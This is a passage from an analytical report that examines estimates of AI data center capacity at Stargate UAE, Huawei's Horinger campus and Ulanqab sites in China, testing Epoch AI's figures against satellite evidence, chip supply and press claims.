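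By June 2026 the target was less precise, and TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported only that the first phase should be operational before the end of the year. The third quarter passed without an opening. According to TradeArabia's *G42 completes major construction milestones at UAE-US AI Campus* (2026), Khazna announced on December 8 that it had finished the two buildings, that commissioning was beginning, and that it was mobilizing for the next phase.

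How late the project is depends on what Al Mubarak meant by "ready". If he meant finished buildings, they were at most about ten weeks late, counting from the end of the third quarter. If he meant running AI workloads, the delay was still growing in December, because commissioning had only begun. Either way, Khazna had kept much closer to its schedule on this project than at Ajman.

War may account for part of the delay. The United States and Israel began striking Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. Builders kept working on the Abu Dhabi campus after taking measures to protect workers at the height of the fighting, according to people who spoke to the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية for *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). But Khazna fell more than a year behind schedule at Ajman before the war, so a delay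 of a few weeks at Stargate UAE would not be surprising even in peacetime.

All the evidence that the buildings are complete comes from Khazna. Telecompaper, TradeArabia, MEED and Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) all reported the same announcement, so they count as one source.

### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* is the main outside assessment of the site. Epoch AI updated the entry on November 18, 2026, but its only high-resolution image was from November 16, 2025. That image shows two partly built structures and no clear evidence of work on others. Epoch AI puts current capacity at zero and projects that the two buildings will be operational, with 200 MW of IT power, on December 1, 2026.

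Epoch AI estimated this date by comparing Stargate with Ajman. In November 2025, the Stargate buildings looked three to six months behind the Ajman building but were going up faster. Khazna expected to finish Ajman in December 2026, so Epoch AI judged that Stargate's first 200 MW could be ready at the same time. Khazna had broken ground at Ajman about eight months before land clearing at Stargate, which is consistent with the faster pace.

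Epoch AI's forecast for Stargate UAE was nearly right about when construction would end but a little early about when operation would begin. The forecast depended partly on Khazna, because it used the image to compare the two sites but took the calendar date from Khazna's schedule for Ajman. If Khazna had been wrong about Ajman again, the forecast would probably have been wrong too.

The two 200 MW figures are not independent either, because Epoch AI appears to have accepted the developer's figure of 100 MW per building. Epoch AI lists the site's cooling type as unknown, so it could not have calculated the power from fans and chillers as it did at Google's Omaha site. Its usual error factor of 1.4 may not apply to a number obtained this way. A sharp image of the finished cooling equipment would provide the first real test of the 200 MW figure.

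To estimate when the full 1 GW would be complete, Epoch AI had to assume a construction schedule. In its optimistic case, Khazna would start eight more 100 MW buildings simultaneously in December 2025 and finish each in a year and a half, completing the cluster by the third quarter of 2027. Epoch AI's median estimate is January 2028 because builders usually stagger such work, as they did at Abilene.

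Khazna's latest statement makes January 2028 look too early. If the company was only mobilizing for the next phase in December 2026, the eight buildings would start about a year later than in the optimistic case. Delaying the schedule by a year gives mid-2028 at the earliest and a median around January 2029. G42's reported three-year estimate, October 2028, lies between the two. If Khazna started some buildings during 2026, it could still finish sooner. Sentinel-2's free images should be sharp enough to show whether it cleared the land for them.

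### The chips behind the 2028 projection

Epoch AI projects 253,000 H100e for the first 200 MW and 2,021,000 H100e for the full 1 GW. Power grows fivefold between the two stages, but computing speed grows eightfold. The first stage has

253,000 / 200 = 1,265 H100e per megawatt,

which is close to Abilene's 1,236. The remaining 800 MW would have

(2,021,000 − 253,000) / 800 = 2,210 H100e per megawatt.

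The later buildings would therefore do 75% more computing per megawatt than the first two. This is because Epoch AI matches each stage of a site to the chips it expects to be available by then, and it expects the chips of 2028 to be much more efficient. If every building did only as much computing per megawatt as the first two, the 1 GW cluster would reach 1,265,000 H100e. The other 756,000 H100e, more than a third of the projected total, depends on better chips rather than on Khazna's construction.

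If the cluster opened a year late, the same method could assign it newer chips and produce an even higher figure in H100e. The projected megawatts are safer to compare with other sites, but they also depend on eight buildings that were not visible in the latest sharp image.

### What the export approvals allow

The UAE needs US approval to import Nvidia's most advanced chips, so the approvals provide some evidence about what G42 can install. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, one of Nvidia's Blackwell products, according to Kamel. With the round values used earlier for a recent Nvidia GPU (1.2 kW per chip, multiplied by 1.74 for the rest of the servers and other IT equipment), each chip needs about 2.09 kW of IT power. The approval then covers

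35,000 × 2.09 kW ≈ 73 MW,

or just over a third of Stargate's first 200 MW. If the Department was counting "superchips" with two GPUs each, the figure would be about 146 MW. Neither reading fills the two buildings, which would need roughly 96,000 GPUs.

An approval limits how many chips a company may buy and does not show that Nvidia has delivered them. It applies to the company rather than to a site, so G42 could divide the chips between Stargate UAE and Ajman, whose combined 300 MW would need about 144,000 GPUs.

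Epoch AI also cites reported export agreements under which G42, Oracle or both can acquire 100,000 state-of-the-art Nvidia chips a year. One year's allowance would be about enough for the first 200 MW. The 2028 projection is harder to meet under this limit. Two years of purchases would total 200,000 chips, which would have to average about 10 H100e each to reach the projected 2,021,000 H100e. That is four times the speed of the GPU in the example. Later chips may come closer to that speed, and the United States may approve more chips for export. American cloud companies could also bring in their own chips, since the Commerce Department reserved the campus's computing for them and other approved cloud providers. Without at least one of these changes, chip supply could limit the cluster more than the supply of buildings does.

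Al Mubarak said in December 2025 that the UAE had "a couple of thousand" chips. Two thousand GPUs need only about 4 MW, but S&P Global had reported in October that Khazna was operating 25 facilities with more than 360 MW of capacity. Even if he meant only the newest types of chip, the difference is a reason not to treat a Gulf developer's total megawatts as AI capacity.

### Iranian strikes and the location of Stargate UAE

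In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The Straits Times reported in September that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted. Capacity datasets rarely have to account for this kind of damage, which can put a complete, fully equipped building partly out of service from one date to the next.

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. The video included a map of the supposed location, captioned with a boast that Iran could see everything. Two people with knowledge of the project later told Reuters that the complex was indeed near Al Dhafra Air Base, on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi, which Reuters said had not been publicly known. The base hosts US troops, and Iran had already targeted it during the war.

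The location also matters for measurement. *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (Arana, 2026) reports that Vantor, one of the two major US satellite image companies, has long refused to distribute images of US and allied bases. A data center near Al Dhafra might fall within the area that Vantor withholds, even in peacetime, but Vantor's public policy is not detailed enough to confirm this.

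### Satellite images during the war

Planet Labs operates more than 200 satellites, which can photograph most of the Earth's land every day. It normally released its sharp images within hours. On March 6, 2026, it began delaying new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by four days. A few days later it extended the delay to 14 days and expanded the area to include all of Iran and nearby allied bases. Planet said it wanted to stop adversaries from using the images to target allied personnel and civilians.

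A two-week delay in satellite images matters much less for tracking a building that takes 18 months to finish than for reporting on a war. In GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026), Bellingcat's head of research said the delay made facts harder to establish while events were still developing.

The next restriction was more serious for construction tracking. On April 4, Planet began withholding images of the region indefinitely. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) gives a retroactive cutoff of March 8 local time, although many outlets gave March 9 as the date of the last available images. Planet told customers that the US government had asked all satellite image providers to withhold images voluntarily. Planet would still release some images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. US licenses for satellite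 companies allow the government to order such a restriction, a power called shutter control that it had never formally used.

Vantor announced its own limits and denied that any government had required them. During a conflict, it may restrict who can order new images or buy old ones of places where US and allied forces are operating or that an adversary is attacking. The limit on old images matters for data centers because analysts need earlier images of a site to tell when a roof or a row of chillers appeared.

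Journalists still bought sharp images from Airbus in France for a few hundred dollars each, though Airbus declined to discuss its policy for the region. They also used free images from Europe's Sentinel satellites. Sentinel-2 images had been sharp enough to show the ground disturbance and the roof at Ajman, so the same kind of check was possible at Stargate UAE throughout the war, but counting the cooling units there would have required a sharper image.

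Epoch AI's images of Stargate UAE stop in November 2025, more than three months before the war, so these restrictions do not explain why they stop. Epoch AI also doesn't depend only on American suppliers. The Federation of American Scientists credits Airbus for the Epoch AI images it reproduces of Abilene, Colossus and an Amazon site in Mississippi. The restrictions may have made a newer image harder to obtain, but it is unknown whether Epoch AI tried to buy one.

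Planet's block did not last through the year. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported on July 5 that Planet was restoring its Middle East images, and news media later published a Planet image of a Saudi airport dated September 18. In November, Abdel-Ghani (2026), in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, relayed a New York Times report of new US pressure on satellite companies to withhold high-resolution images of conflict zones, particularly in the Middle East. Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported on November 30 that images of the war were being held back at Washington's request. On December 2, NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reported that commercial satellite companies were limiting coverage of the region, amid fears in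 Washington that Iran was using the images to target US military sites.

Limits were in force again when Khazna announced on December 8 that its two buildings were complete. Anyone who wants to check this with a new high-resolution image may need a supplier outside the United States.

### A campus that may be split up

The war may also change the campus. Four people told Reuters that the 5 GW project would probably become a network of data centers across the UAE instead of a single campus. An industry executive and another person briefed on the matter expected the first phase to continue as planned, with some added protection from aerial attacks. G42 said work was progressing as planned and the specifics were under continuous review. Reuters could not determine how close officials were to a final plan.

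As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI's dataset treats buildings less than 10 km apart as one site. If the government does spread the project out, the 5 GW will never appear there as a single entry. A national total could still include all of it, but a ranking of individual sites would split it across several entries.

Officials were also considering putting some facilities underground and the most sensitive ones inside mountains. Analysts could then no longer infer the planned rack layout from the foundations, but some cooling equipment would probably remain visible because the servers would still have to release their heat. The plans may also include extra backup cooling, which could lead analysts to overestimate capacity. If half the visible units were spares for use after an attack, Epoch AI's cooling model would give an estimate of twice the true IT power.

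## Huawei's Horinger campus in China

Huawei is China's biggest developer of AI chips and uses them in its own data centers. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* put Huawei's campus in Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, at 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100e. Epoch AI could calculate the power itself because it had sharp images of the finished cooling equipment, whereas it took its 200 MW figure for Stargate UAE from the developer. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) explains the estimate.

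Huawei broke ground on the campus on October 8, 2023. China Daily's *Huawei cloud data center starts up in Hohhot* (2023) gave its area as 398 hectares and its planned capacity as over 1 million servers, but didn't give its power capacity in megawatts or the number of AI chips. Despite its headline, the article describes only the groundbreaking, and Epoch AI dates the first operating AI building to June 2025. A server may contain several AI chips or none, so the planned number of servers can't be compared with an estimate of the number of chips.

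### Three zones, one of them excluded

Builders demolished villages to make room for three zones, West, South and North. All three contain nearly identical three-story buildings, but the amount of cooling equipment on the roofs differs. In an image from August 18, 2026, one building in the North zone had three cooling towers and several small chillers, and another had no visible cooling equipment. Two buildings in the South zone had many more units. With so little cooling, the North zone is unlikely to house powerful AI chips, and Cottier and Bye left it out.

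The equipment had not changed for at least six months, which makes it less likely that a building with little cooling is just unfinished. The estimate is too low if Huawei runs AI chips in the North zone, and too high if much of the South and West zones runs ordinary cloud services. Cottier and Bye cite Huawei documents that count against the ordinary cloud explanation, because they describe "hypernode" servers at the campus, a type designed mainly for training and running large models.

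That left four finished buildings, two in the West zone and two in the South. Cottier and Bye used the buildings' cooling equipment to estimate a combined IT power capacity of 286 MW. The table shows what each building adds in Epoch AI's timeline, which also includes a fifth building under construction.

| Building | Zone | Running by | Main evidence | IT power added (MW) | H100e added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
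| 1 | West | June 11, 2025 | Moving fans | 42 | 19,000 |
| 4 | South | May 12, 2026 | Moving fans and parked cars | 45 | 22,000 |
| 5 | South | August 18, 2026 | Moving fans | 83 | 40,000 |
| 2 | West | December 22, 2026 (projected) | Government filing | 46 | 23,000 |
| 6 | South | February 17, 2028 (projected) | Construction times of earlier buildings | 135 | 37,000 |

The first four rows add up to 216 MW instead of 286 MW because Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of the racks are empty.

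### Fans, vapor and a government filing

Building 1 already looked complete in February 2025, and a satellite image from June 11 showed colored "ghosts" on some of its cooling towers. Spinning fans leave these ghosts because imaging satellites record different colors a fraction of a second apart, and the fans move in between. On March 5, 2026, there appeared to be water vapor above some of the towers, which suggests that the towers were still operating.

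Building 4 also had cooling towers by that day, but they gave off no visible vapor, and a crane still stood over the building. Epoch AI didn't count it until May 12, when an image showed moving fans and cars parked out front.

The table gives the dates of the images, so the buildings may have started running earlier. Building 5, for example, was almost complete on May 12 and running on August 18, so it may have started at any point in the 14 weeks between. Moving fans also don't prove that a building is in full operation, since engineers may run them to test the cooling system before most of the servers are in use.

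No image shows Building 2 running. It looked structurally complete on June 7, with some construction equipment still around it. A local government announced that the building passed a "completion acceptance filing" around September 23, and called this a critical step toward operation. To estimate when the building would start running, Epoch AI uses the filing date as the date of structural completion and adds three months for installing servers. Three months is reasonable, since about three and a half months passed between the image that showed Building 1 complete and the one that showed its fans moving.

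The filing improved the estimate. Counting three months from the June image would have put Building 2 in operation in early September, but the announcement implies that it was not operating then. Huawei may have begun installing servers before the filing, however, so the building could open before December 22.

### From Huawei's sales to 81,000 H100e

Cottier and Bye inferred the chips from estimates of Huawei's sales, with a lag of four months instead of the one quarter that Epoch AI normally uses. This gave a mix of two chips for Building 1, mostly the Ascend 910C with some of the older 910B, and only 910Cs for the other finished buildings. The three running buildings would then contain about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. Huawei's disclosures put the 910C at about 0.76 H100e, so

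105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000 H100e,

and the 910Bs account for the small remainder.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. The campus would have received 11% to 12% of them, which is plausible for one of the company's main sites. Xinhua's *呼和浩特绿色算力产业发展观察* (2026) reports about 20,000 AI accelerator cards at a China Mobile center in the same development area and calls the center the largest single liquid-cooled AI center of any telecoms operator. Huawei's campus would have more than five times as many cards.

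The supply check does not confirm the type of chip. In a separate analysis of Huawei's chip roadmap, Epoch AI estimated that half of the company's 2026 production would be the newer Ascend 950PR, which does only about half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. Huawei was mass-producing it in the first quarter, early enough for some to have reached Building 5 by August. If so, the campus has less computing capacity than Epoch AI estimates.

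Cottier and Bye give a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e for the running buildings. Epoch AI's central projection for the whole campus in 2028 is also 141,000 H100e, but the two figures are unrelated.

### The occupancy adjustment

Epoch AI explains the missing 70 MW in its note on Building 6. As with the other buildings, it multiplied the capacity by the reported rack occupancy rate for the Horinger New Area, the development zone that contains the campus. The rate is about 76%:

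286 MW × 0.76 ≈ 217 MW.

The timeline lists 216 MW once Building 2 opens. The difference is due to rounding, since 216 / 286 = 75.5%. Reversing the calculation gives full capacities of about 225 MW for the three running buildings combined and 61 MW for Building 2.

The "IT power" figure for Horinger counts only the share of capacity that Epoch AI believes has servers installed. This is a narrower measure than the one in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which adds each building's full 103 MW as soon as Epoch AI considers the building operational.

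This difference can affect how campuses rank. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* gives 221 MW and 123,000 H100e for another campus in Inner Mongolia and describes no occupancy adjustment. By these figures, VNET's campus has 30% more power than Huawei's. Without the adjustment, Huawei's would have 225 MW, about the same as VNET's. Huawei's 107,000 H100e would still be lower than VNET's total.

### Does the area's rate fit Huawei?

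Inner Mongolia News' *算力规模全国第一后* (2026) counts 62 computing centers in the New Area, whose owners include China's three big telecoms companies, several banks, Huawei, and the video companies ByteDance and Kuaishou. A bank's backup servers and a hall of AI chips are unlikely to fill up at the same rate.

China Mobile, which runs another campus in the area, had equipment in 23,400 of its 28,900 racks there in August 2026, according to Inner Mongolia Daily's *从“中国云谷”到“绿色算力高地”* (2026). This is 81%, close to the area's rate. If Huawei's running buildings were also 81% full, they would have about 182 MW and 87,000 H100e. But China Mobile has had ten years to fill its campus, which opened in 2016, while two of Huawei's three running buildings opened in 2026.

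A new building fills gradually, so Building 5 may have been well below 76% in August. But Huawei makes its own chips and may time its buildings to match its supply, so they could fill faster than a telecoms company's. The rate also counts racks rather than megawatts, and an AI rack may draw ten times as much power as an ordinary one. If the area's AI racks were full and its older racks half empty, 76% would be too low an estimate for Huawei.

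The running buildings would hold about 54,000 H100e at half occupancy and 107,000 at full occupancy. Both figures are within Cottier and Bye's interval. Allowing for some empty racks is probably more realistic than assuming there are none, especially in the first months, but it makes the entry harder to compare with others. Listing the full capacity and the occupancy rate separately would avoid this.

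Servers in an occupied rack may also be idle. ChinAI's *New-type AI Storage Research Report (Part 2)* relays an MIT Technology Review article citing Chinese media reports that up to 80% of China's newly built computing resources are unused. The 80% figure is an upper limit for the whole country and measures use rather than installation, so it can't replace the 76%. It is still a reason not to treat 81,000 H100e as the amount of computing that Huawei's customers actually use.

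Inner Mongolia News also puts the total AI computing capacity of the New Area's data centers at 143 exaflop/s, without giving a number format. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's campus alone has 160 exaflop/s at 8 bits. The official total should be larger because it includes the campus, so officials may be counting at 16 bits. If Huawei's chips are half as fast at that precision, as Nvidia's are, the campus would account for 80 exaflop/s, or 56% of the total. If the official figure is for 8 bits, either it leaves out some of Huawei's chips or Epoch AI's estimate is too high.

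### 5.5% or 7% of Colossus 2

Cottier and Bye write that Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world, and that Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much. Epoch AI's figures from late November give a lower share:

81,000 / 1,475,000 ≈ 5.5%.

The likely reason is that Colossus 2 grew. The full version of the report came out on November 6, according to Epoch AI. Using Epoch AI's earlier November figure of 1,112,000 H100e for Colossus 2, Horinger has 7.3% of Colossus 2's capacity.

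The late-November figures also give about 7% (104,000 / 1,475,000 ≈ 7.1%), but only if they include Building 2, which Epoch AI did not expect to open until December 22. The match appears to be a coincidence, because Cottier and Bye compare Colossus 2 with the 81,000 H100e in the running buildings.

The uncertainty in the Horinger estimate matters more than which of these percentages is used. The estimate's 90% interval runs from 2.4% to 9.6% of Colossus 2's late-November capacity, so Cottier and Bye's broader claim that the campus has less than a tenth of that capacity holds across the whole interval.

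### Computing per megawatt

Horinger's capacity is 14% of Colossus 2's when measured by IT power, which is two and a half times the percentage when measured by computing speed. The table compares Horinger's ratio of computing speed to IT power with the ratios for VNET's campus and Abilene.

| Site | Estimated chips | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | Ascend 910C, some 910B | 170 | 81,000 | 476 |
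| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Ascend 910C | 221 | 123,000 | 557 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,236 |

The occupancy adjustment does not affect Horinger's ratio, because it reduces power and computing by the same proportion.

A single building at Abilene has 103 MW and 127,000 H100e. Huawei's three running buildings at Horinger together have 65% more power than that but 36% less computing speed, so which site ranks higher depends on whether capacity is measured in megawatts or H100e.

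Huawei's chips each draw less power than Nvidia's, so a megawatt can run more of them. The buildings with only 910Cs have about 640 chips per megawatt, compared with roughly 495 Nvidia chips at Abilene. But each Nvidia chip has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, compared with only 0.76 for each 910C.

Abilene's ratio is 2.6 times Horinger's. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball, Xie and colleagues (2025) found the same factor between Huawei's 910C system and Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. This agreement supports Epoch AI's assumptions about the hardware but doesn't confirm what is inside the buildings at Horinger.

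The difference between the two Chinese sites is less meaningful. Excluding Building 1, which has older chips, raises Horinger's ratio only to 484, well below VNET's 557. Since Epoch AI assumes the same chip at both sites, it must have allowed for more power per chip at Horinger, about 1.57 kW compared with 1.36 kW. Modeling alone can therefore produce a 15% gap between Chinese entries. The gap with Abilene is far too large to explain this way, and the evidence for Abilene's power is firmer. Oracle said in September that six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, had been delivered to the customer, which matches Epoch AI's 103 MW per building.

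Horinger's ratio may fall further when Building 6 opens. The building can reportedly support 100,000 accelerator cards from Huawei's Ascend 950 series. Epoch AI assumes that they will be the 950DT, which does about 0.505 H100e, and applies the same occupancy rate:

100,000 × 0.76 × 0.505 ≈ 38,000 H100e,

close to the 37,000 in the timeline. With 135 MW of IT power, the building would have only about 274 H100e per megawatt, and the ratio for the whole campus would drop to about 400. The newer chip does fewer 8-bit operations than the 910C partly because Huawei made its computing dies smaller, probably to get more working chips from a less advanced manufacturing process. It has more memory bandwidth, though, meaning that it can move data to and from memory faster. It also runs twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8, which a measure based on 8-bit speed leaves out.

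### Objections to the measure

Published criticism concerns the H100e unit more than the estimate for this campus. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses H100e but warns that counting operations per second is not enough. Epoch AI agrees in its roadmap analysis, noting that the unit leaves out memory, chip links, and software.

Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips probably achieve a smaller share of their theoretical speed, which would make the real gap wider than a factor of 2.6. The gap in memory bandwidth is smaller. A 910C moves about 3.2 terabytes per second and a B300 moves 8, so with the number of chips per megawatt given above, Abilene has about 1.9 times as much memory bandwidth per megawatt as Horinger. This may be the better comparison for running models.

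Patel and colleagues also note that China has abundant power, so inefficient chips raise an operator's costs but need not limit how much computing it can install. They argue that Huawei's advantage is in the whole system rather than the chip. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's rack links 72. At the H100e values above, Huawei's system has about 290 H100e and Nvidia's 180, although Huawei's uses far more space and power.

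### Horinger and the rest of China

Cottier and Bye searched for AI data centers across China's major hubs and reviewed several of the largest candidates in depth. Of those, only VNET's campus and a Huawei site in Wuhu seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Their conclusion that Horinger is probably one of the largest in China is reasonable, but it depends on which sites they could find.

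Such a search might miss a site like the one Tom's Hardware described in August 2026. The article relayed a Bloomberg story, based on one unnamed source, that the AI developer Z.ai had finished a 1 GW data center using only Chinese chips and had switched on part of it. If the 1 GW is IT power and the chips are 910Cs, filling the site would take about 640,000 of them, or 70% of all that Huawei had sold by the end of March. Most of the site was therefore probably still empty, unless Z.ai has another large supplier. But if even a fifth of it was running, it would exceed Horinger in power.

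TechNode (2026), citing people familiar with DeepSeek's plans, reports that the company intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data center it is building in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek has not yet deployed these chips, but at 0.505 H100e each, they would match Horinger's current computing capacity.

The comparison with Colossus 2 is a poor measure of the gap in computing capacity between the United States and China, because it compares single sites. Almost nine-tenths of the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March are at other sites, and Chinese companies also use foreign chips. When US sales of Nvidia chips to China were resuming, SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek still generated most of its output on Western hardware.

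Production figures are more useful for comparing Huawei with Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e, and Nvidia to ship 23 million H100e. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, limited mainly by the supply of high-bandwidth memory, according to Epoch AI.

This shortage also limits what Huawei can build at Horinger. One report suggests that an unconfirmed second phase could bring the campus to as many as 50 buildings. If each contained as many chips as Epoch AI projects for Building 6, the campus would need 3.8 million chips, about two and a half times Huawei's expected production for 2026.

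## Ulanqab's announced gigawatts in China

VNET's campus, which served as a comparison for Huawei's at Horinger, is in Ulanqab, a windy city in Inner Mongolia about 240 km from Beijing. Cheap wind power and cool air have drawn many other developers there. *We Visited China’s Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros et al., 2026), a SemiAnalysis report on a September visit, cites a local count of 22 data center projects and nearly 30,000 construction workers in one industrial zone.

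The evidence for three of the city's projects varies widely. The energy company Envision announced that it had opened a campus with over 2 GW planned. Epoch AI estimated the capacity of VNET's campus from satellite images. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the AI developer DeepSeek plans a site of about 1 GW.

### Envision's Galaxy Campus

On August 6, 2026, Envision, which makes wind turbines and batteries, announced the "commissioning" of its Galaxy Campus, "designed to scale to over 2GW of capacity" (Envision, 2026). The main building covers 120,000 square meters. "At full build-out", according to the release, it should deliver one million petaflops (1,000 exaflop/s) and support up to one million AI accelerators. The release does not state how much capacity was running that day.

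Later reports contain several other figures for the project:

| Capacity | What it covers | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 MW | One hall with a new type of power system | Working in September 2026 |
| 120 MW | First phase | Opened in August, with work continuing in October |
| 800 MW | IT power of all four phases | Due by the end of 2027 |
| Over 2 GW | The campus, or the renewable power behind it | Planned |
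| 3 GW | The campus, or all of Envision's sites in Inner Mongolia | Planned |

The 5 MW and 800 MW figures come from Tan and colleagues. Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)* cites a launch-day report that Envision had allocated 120 MW to two Chinese technology companies.

The difference between IT power and facility power can't account for the gap between 800 MW and 2 GW, because even at a peak PUE of 1.4, 800 MW of IT power would need only 1,120 MW. *Envision Turns Wind Power Into AI Power in Northern China* (Lu, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who described the 2 GW as renewable generating capacity. Wind farms produce far less than their rated power on average, so 2 GW of them would suit a campus that draws several hundred megawatts. But Envision's own release applies the figure to the campus, and the company may plan to expand beyond the four phases.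 It is also unclear what the 3 GW covers. EconoTimes' *Envision Activates 800 V DC System for AI Workloads in China* (2026) gives it as the plan for Galaxy, while Tan and colleagues give it as the total for Envision's data center plans in Inner Mongolia.

### Shell, power and chips at Galaxy

Part of the shell is certainly finished. Tan and colleagues toured the campus and wrote that Envision had delivered the first phase within a year and that the rest was still under construction. But even the first phase may have been incomplete. EconoTimes cites a report by the Chinese business magazine Caixin that a contractor was still building and commissioning it on October 24, eleven weeks after the launch. Both accounts could be right if Envision handed over some halls before others.

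Much less is known about the power supply. Envision is building its own wind farms and a dedicated line to the campus, but none of these reports gives the line's capacity or load. The best direct evidence is the 5 MW hall, where Tan and colleagues saw equipment converting grid power into 800-volt direct current for the racks. The 5 MW figure is a lower limit for the campus, because other halls may run on conventional equipment.

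Envision says the 800-volt system is carrying AI workloads, so at least some chips must be installed. The company has not disclosed how many accelerators it has connected, according to EconoTimes, or which type, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*.

The design figures do suggest what type Envision had in mind. One million petaflops divided among one million accelerators is one petaflop/s each. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, at 0.505 H100e, performs

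0.505 × 1.979 ≈ 1.0 petaflop/s

at 8 bits. The match could be a coincidence of round numbers, but a building full of chips from this series is a reasonable reading. At Horinger, Epoch AI's projection for the building that will use them works out at about 1.8 kW of IT power per chip. One million chips would then need 1.8 GW, which fits the 2 GW plan and is more than twice what the 800 MW plan could supply. The first phase could hold

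120,000 kW / 1.8 kW ≈ 67,000 chips,

or about 34,000 H100e. That is 7% of the advertised number of accelerators, and it assumes that every rack is full. The 5 MW hall has room for fewer than 3,000.

An analyst could check the 120 MW figure against a sharp image of the cooling equipment, but would have to know the design. Galaxy has no central chiller plant, and its liquid-cooled and air-cooled servers share one water loop, so someone looking for rows of chillers might conclude that the building was unfinished. A local completion filing, like the one for Building 2 at Horinger, would show when the shell was finished, and meter readings would show the load. Only Envision or its two customers could confirm the number of chips.

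### How 120 MW became 2 GW

In June, Envision (2026) still described Galaxy as "being built". In its August release, Envision said that it had commissioned the campus and, separately, that the campus was designed to scale to over 2 GW. Enerdata's headline merged these statements into a commissioned 2 GW data center, although the article's first sentence refers only to "the initial phase". Someone who read only the headline would overestimate the new capacity by a factor of 17. w.media ran a nearly identical headline, *Envision commissions 2 GW AI infrastructure campus in Inner Mongolia*, and its text also gives the campus "2 GW of capacity" without the word "planned".

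Other articles omit the conditions attached to the computing figures. Global Times' *World's largest single AI computing facility enters operation in China's Ulanqab* (2026) describes the 2 GW as planned but says, in the present tense, that the facility "supports" a million GPUs. Lu reports that the hub "can provide" one million petaflops, which would be more than three times the 315,000 petaflops that China Daily gave as the official total for all of Inner Mongolia in May. Similarly, China Daily's *World's largest AI computing facility completed in Inner Mongolia* (2026) calls the facility "completed" in its title, but the text says only what it "is designed to deliver".

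Most of the August articles are versions of one announcement, so having many of them adds little evidence. Site visits can also lead to this kind of headline. Tom's Hardware based *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* on Tan and colleagues' report, and the full headline mentions the 120 MW only after the 800 MW.

The "world's largest" claim also changed as it was repeated. In its release, Envision claims the largest single AI data center *building*, which is narrower than claiming the largest facility. If the million petaflops are measured at 8-bit precision, the finished building would have about 505,000 H100e. That is four times as much as one building at Abilene, but half as much as the whole Abilene site had in late November.

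### VNET's Bayin campus

VNET, a data center operator, describes its Bayin campus as built for large language models. Epoch AI estimates the campus at 221 MW and 123,000 H100e. Unlike Envision's 2 GW, this estimate covers equipment that is supposed to be running already. Epoch AI followed the buildings in four sharp images, estimated their power with its cooling model, and inferred what was inside from data on chip availability.

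| Building | Structurally complete | Counted as operational | IT power added (MW) | H100e added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2025 | July 1, 2025 | 38 | 21,000 |
| 2 and 5 | August 2025 | November 1, 2025 | 133 | 73,000 |
| 4 | September 2025 | December 1, 2025 | 50 | 29,000 |

The structures are the best-documented part. Analysts could see the chillers in place by February 2025, before any building had a complete roof, and later saw the roofs completed. The power estimate has the usual margin of a factor of 1.4 either way, so it ranges from 158 to 309 MW.

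Building 3 may be missing from the total. Buildings 3 and 4 were both getting their final roofs in August 2025, but the timeline has no entry for Building 3's opening. A later note on construction speed treats Buildings 1 to 5 as operational. If Building 3 is a data hall the size of Building 4, the total is about 50 MW too low.

The opening dates at Bayin are less well supported than those at Horinger, where Epoch AI had the colored traces of spinning fans as evidence. At Bayin, Epoch AI assumed that each building started running three months after its structure was completed. That was about right at Horinger, but an operator like VNET depends on a customer's chips arriving, so a finished building could stay partly empty for longer. With the 76% occupancy that Epoch AI assumed at Horinger but apparently not here, the campus would have 168 MW and about 93,000 H100e. Tan and colleagues dispute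 the common view of Inner Mongolia as "a land of empty datacenter halls", citing their own data, which SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers.

### ByteDance and the chips

Epoch AI lists ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as both chip owner and user, and marks both as "speculative". The type of chip is an inference too. If the campus contains only Huawei's Ascend 910C, at 0.76 H100e each, then it holds

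123,000 / 0.76 ≈ 162,000 chips.

That would be 18% of the 910Cs that Epoch AI estimates Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026, four months after the last of these buildings supposedly opened. One large customer could have bought that many, but the share is high enough to cast some doubt on the assumption. Some of the chips may be foreign instead.

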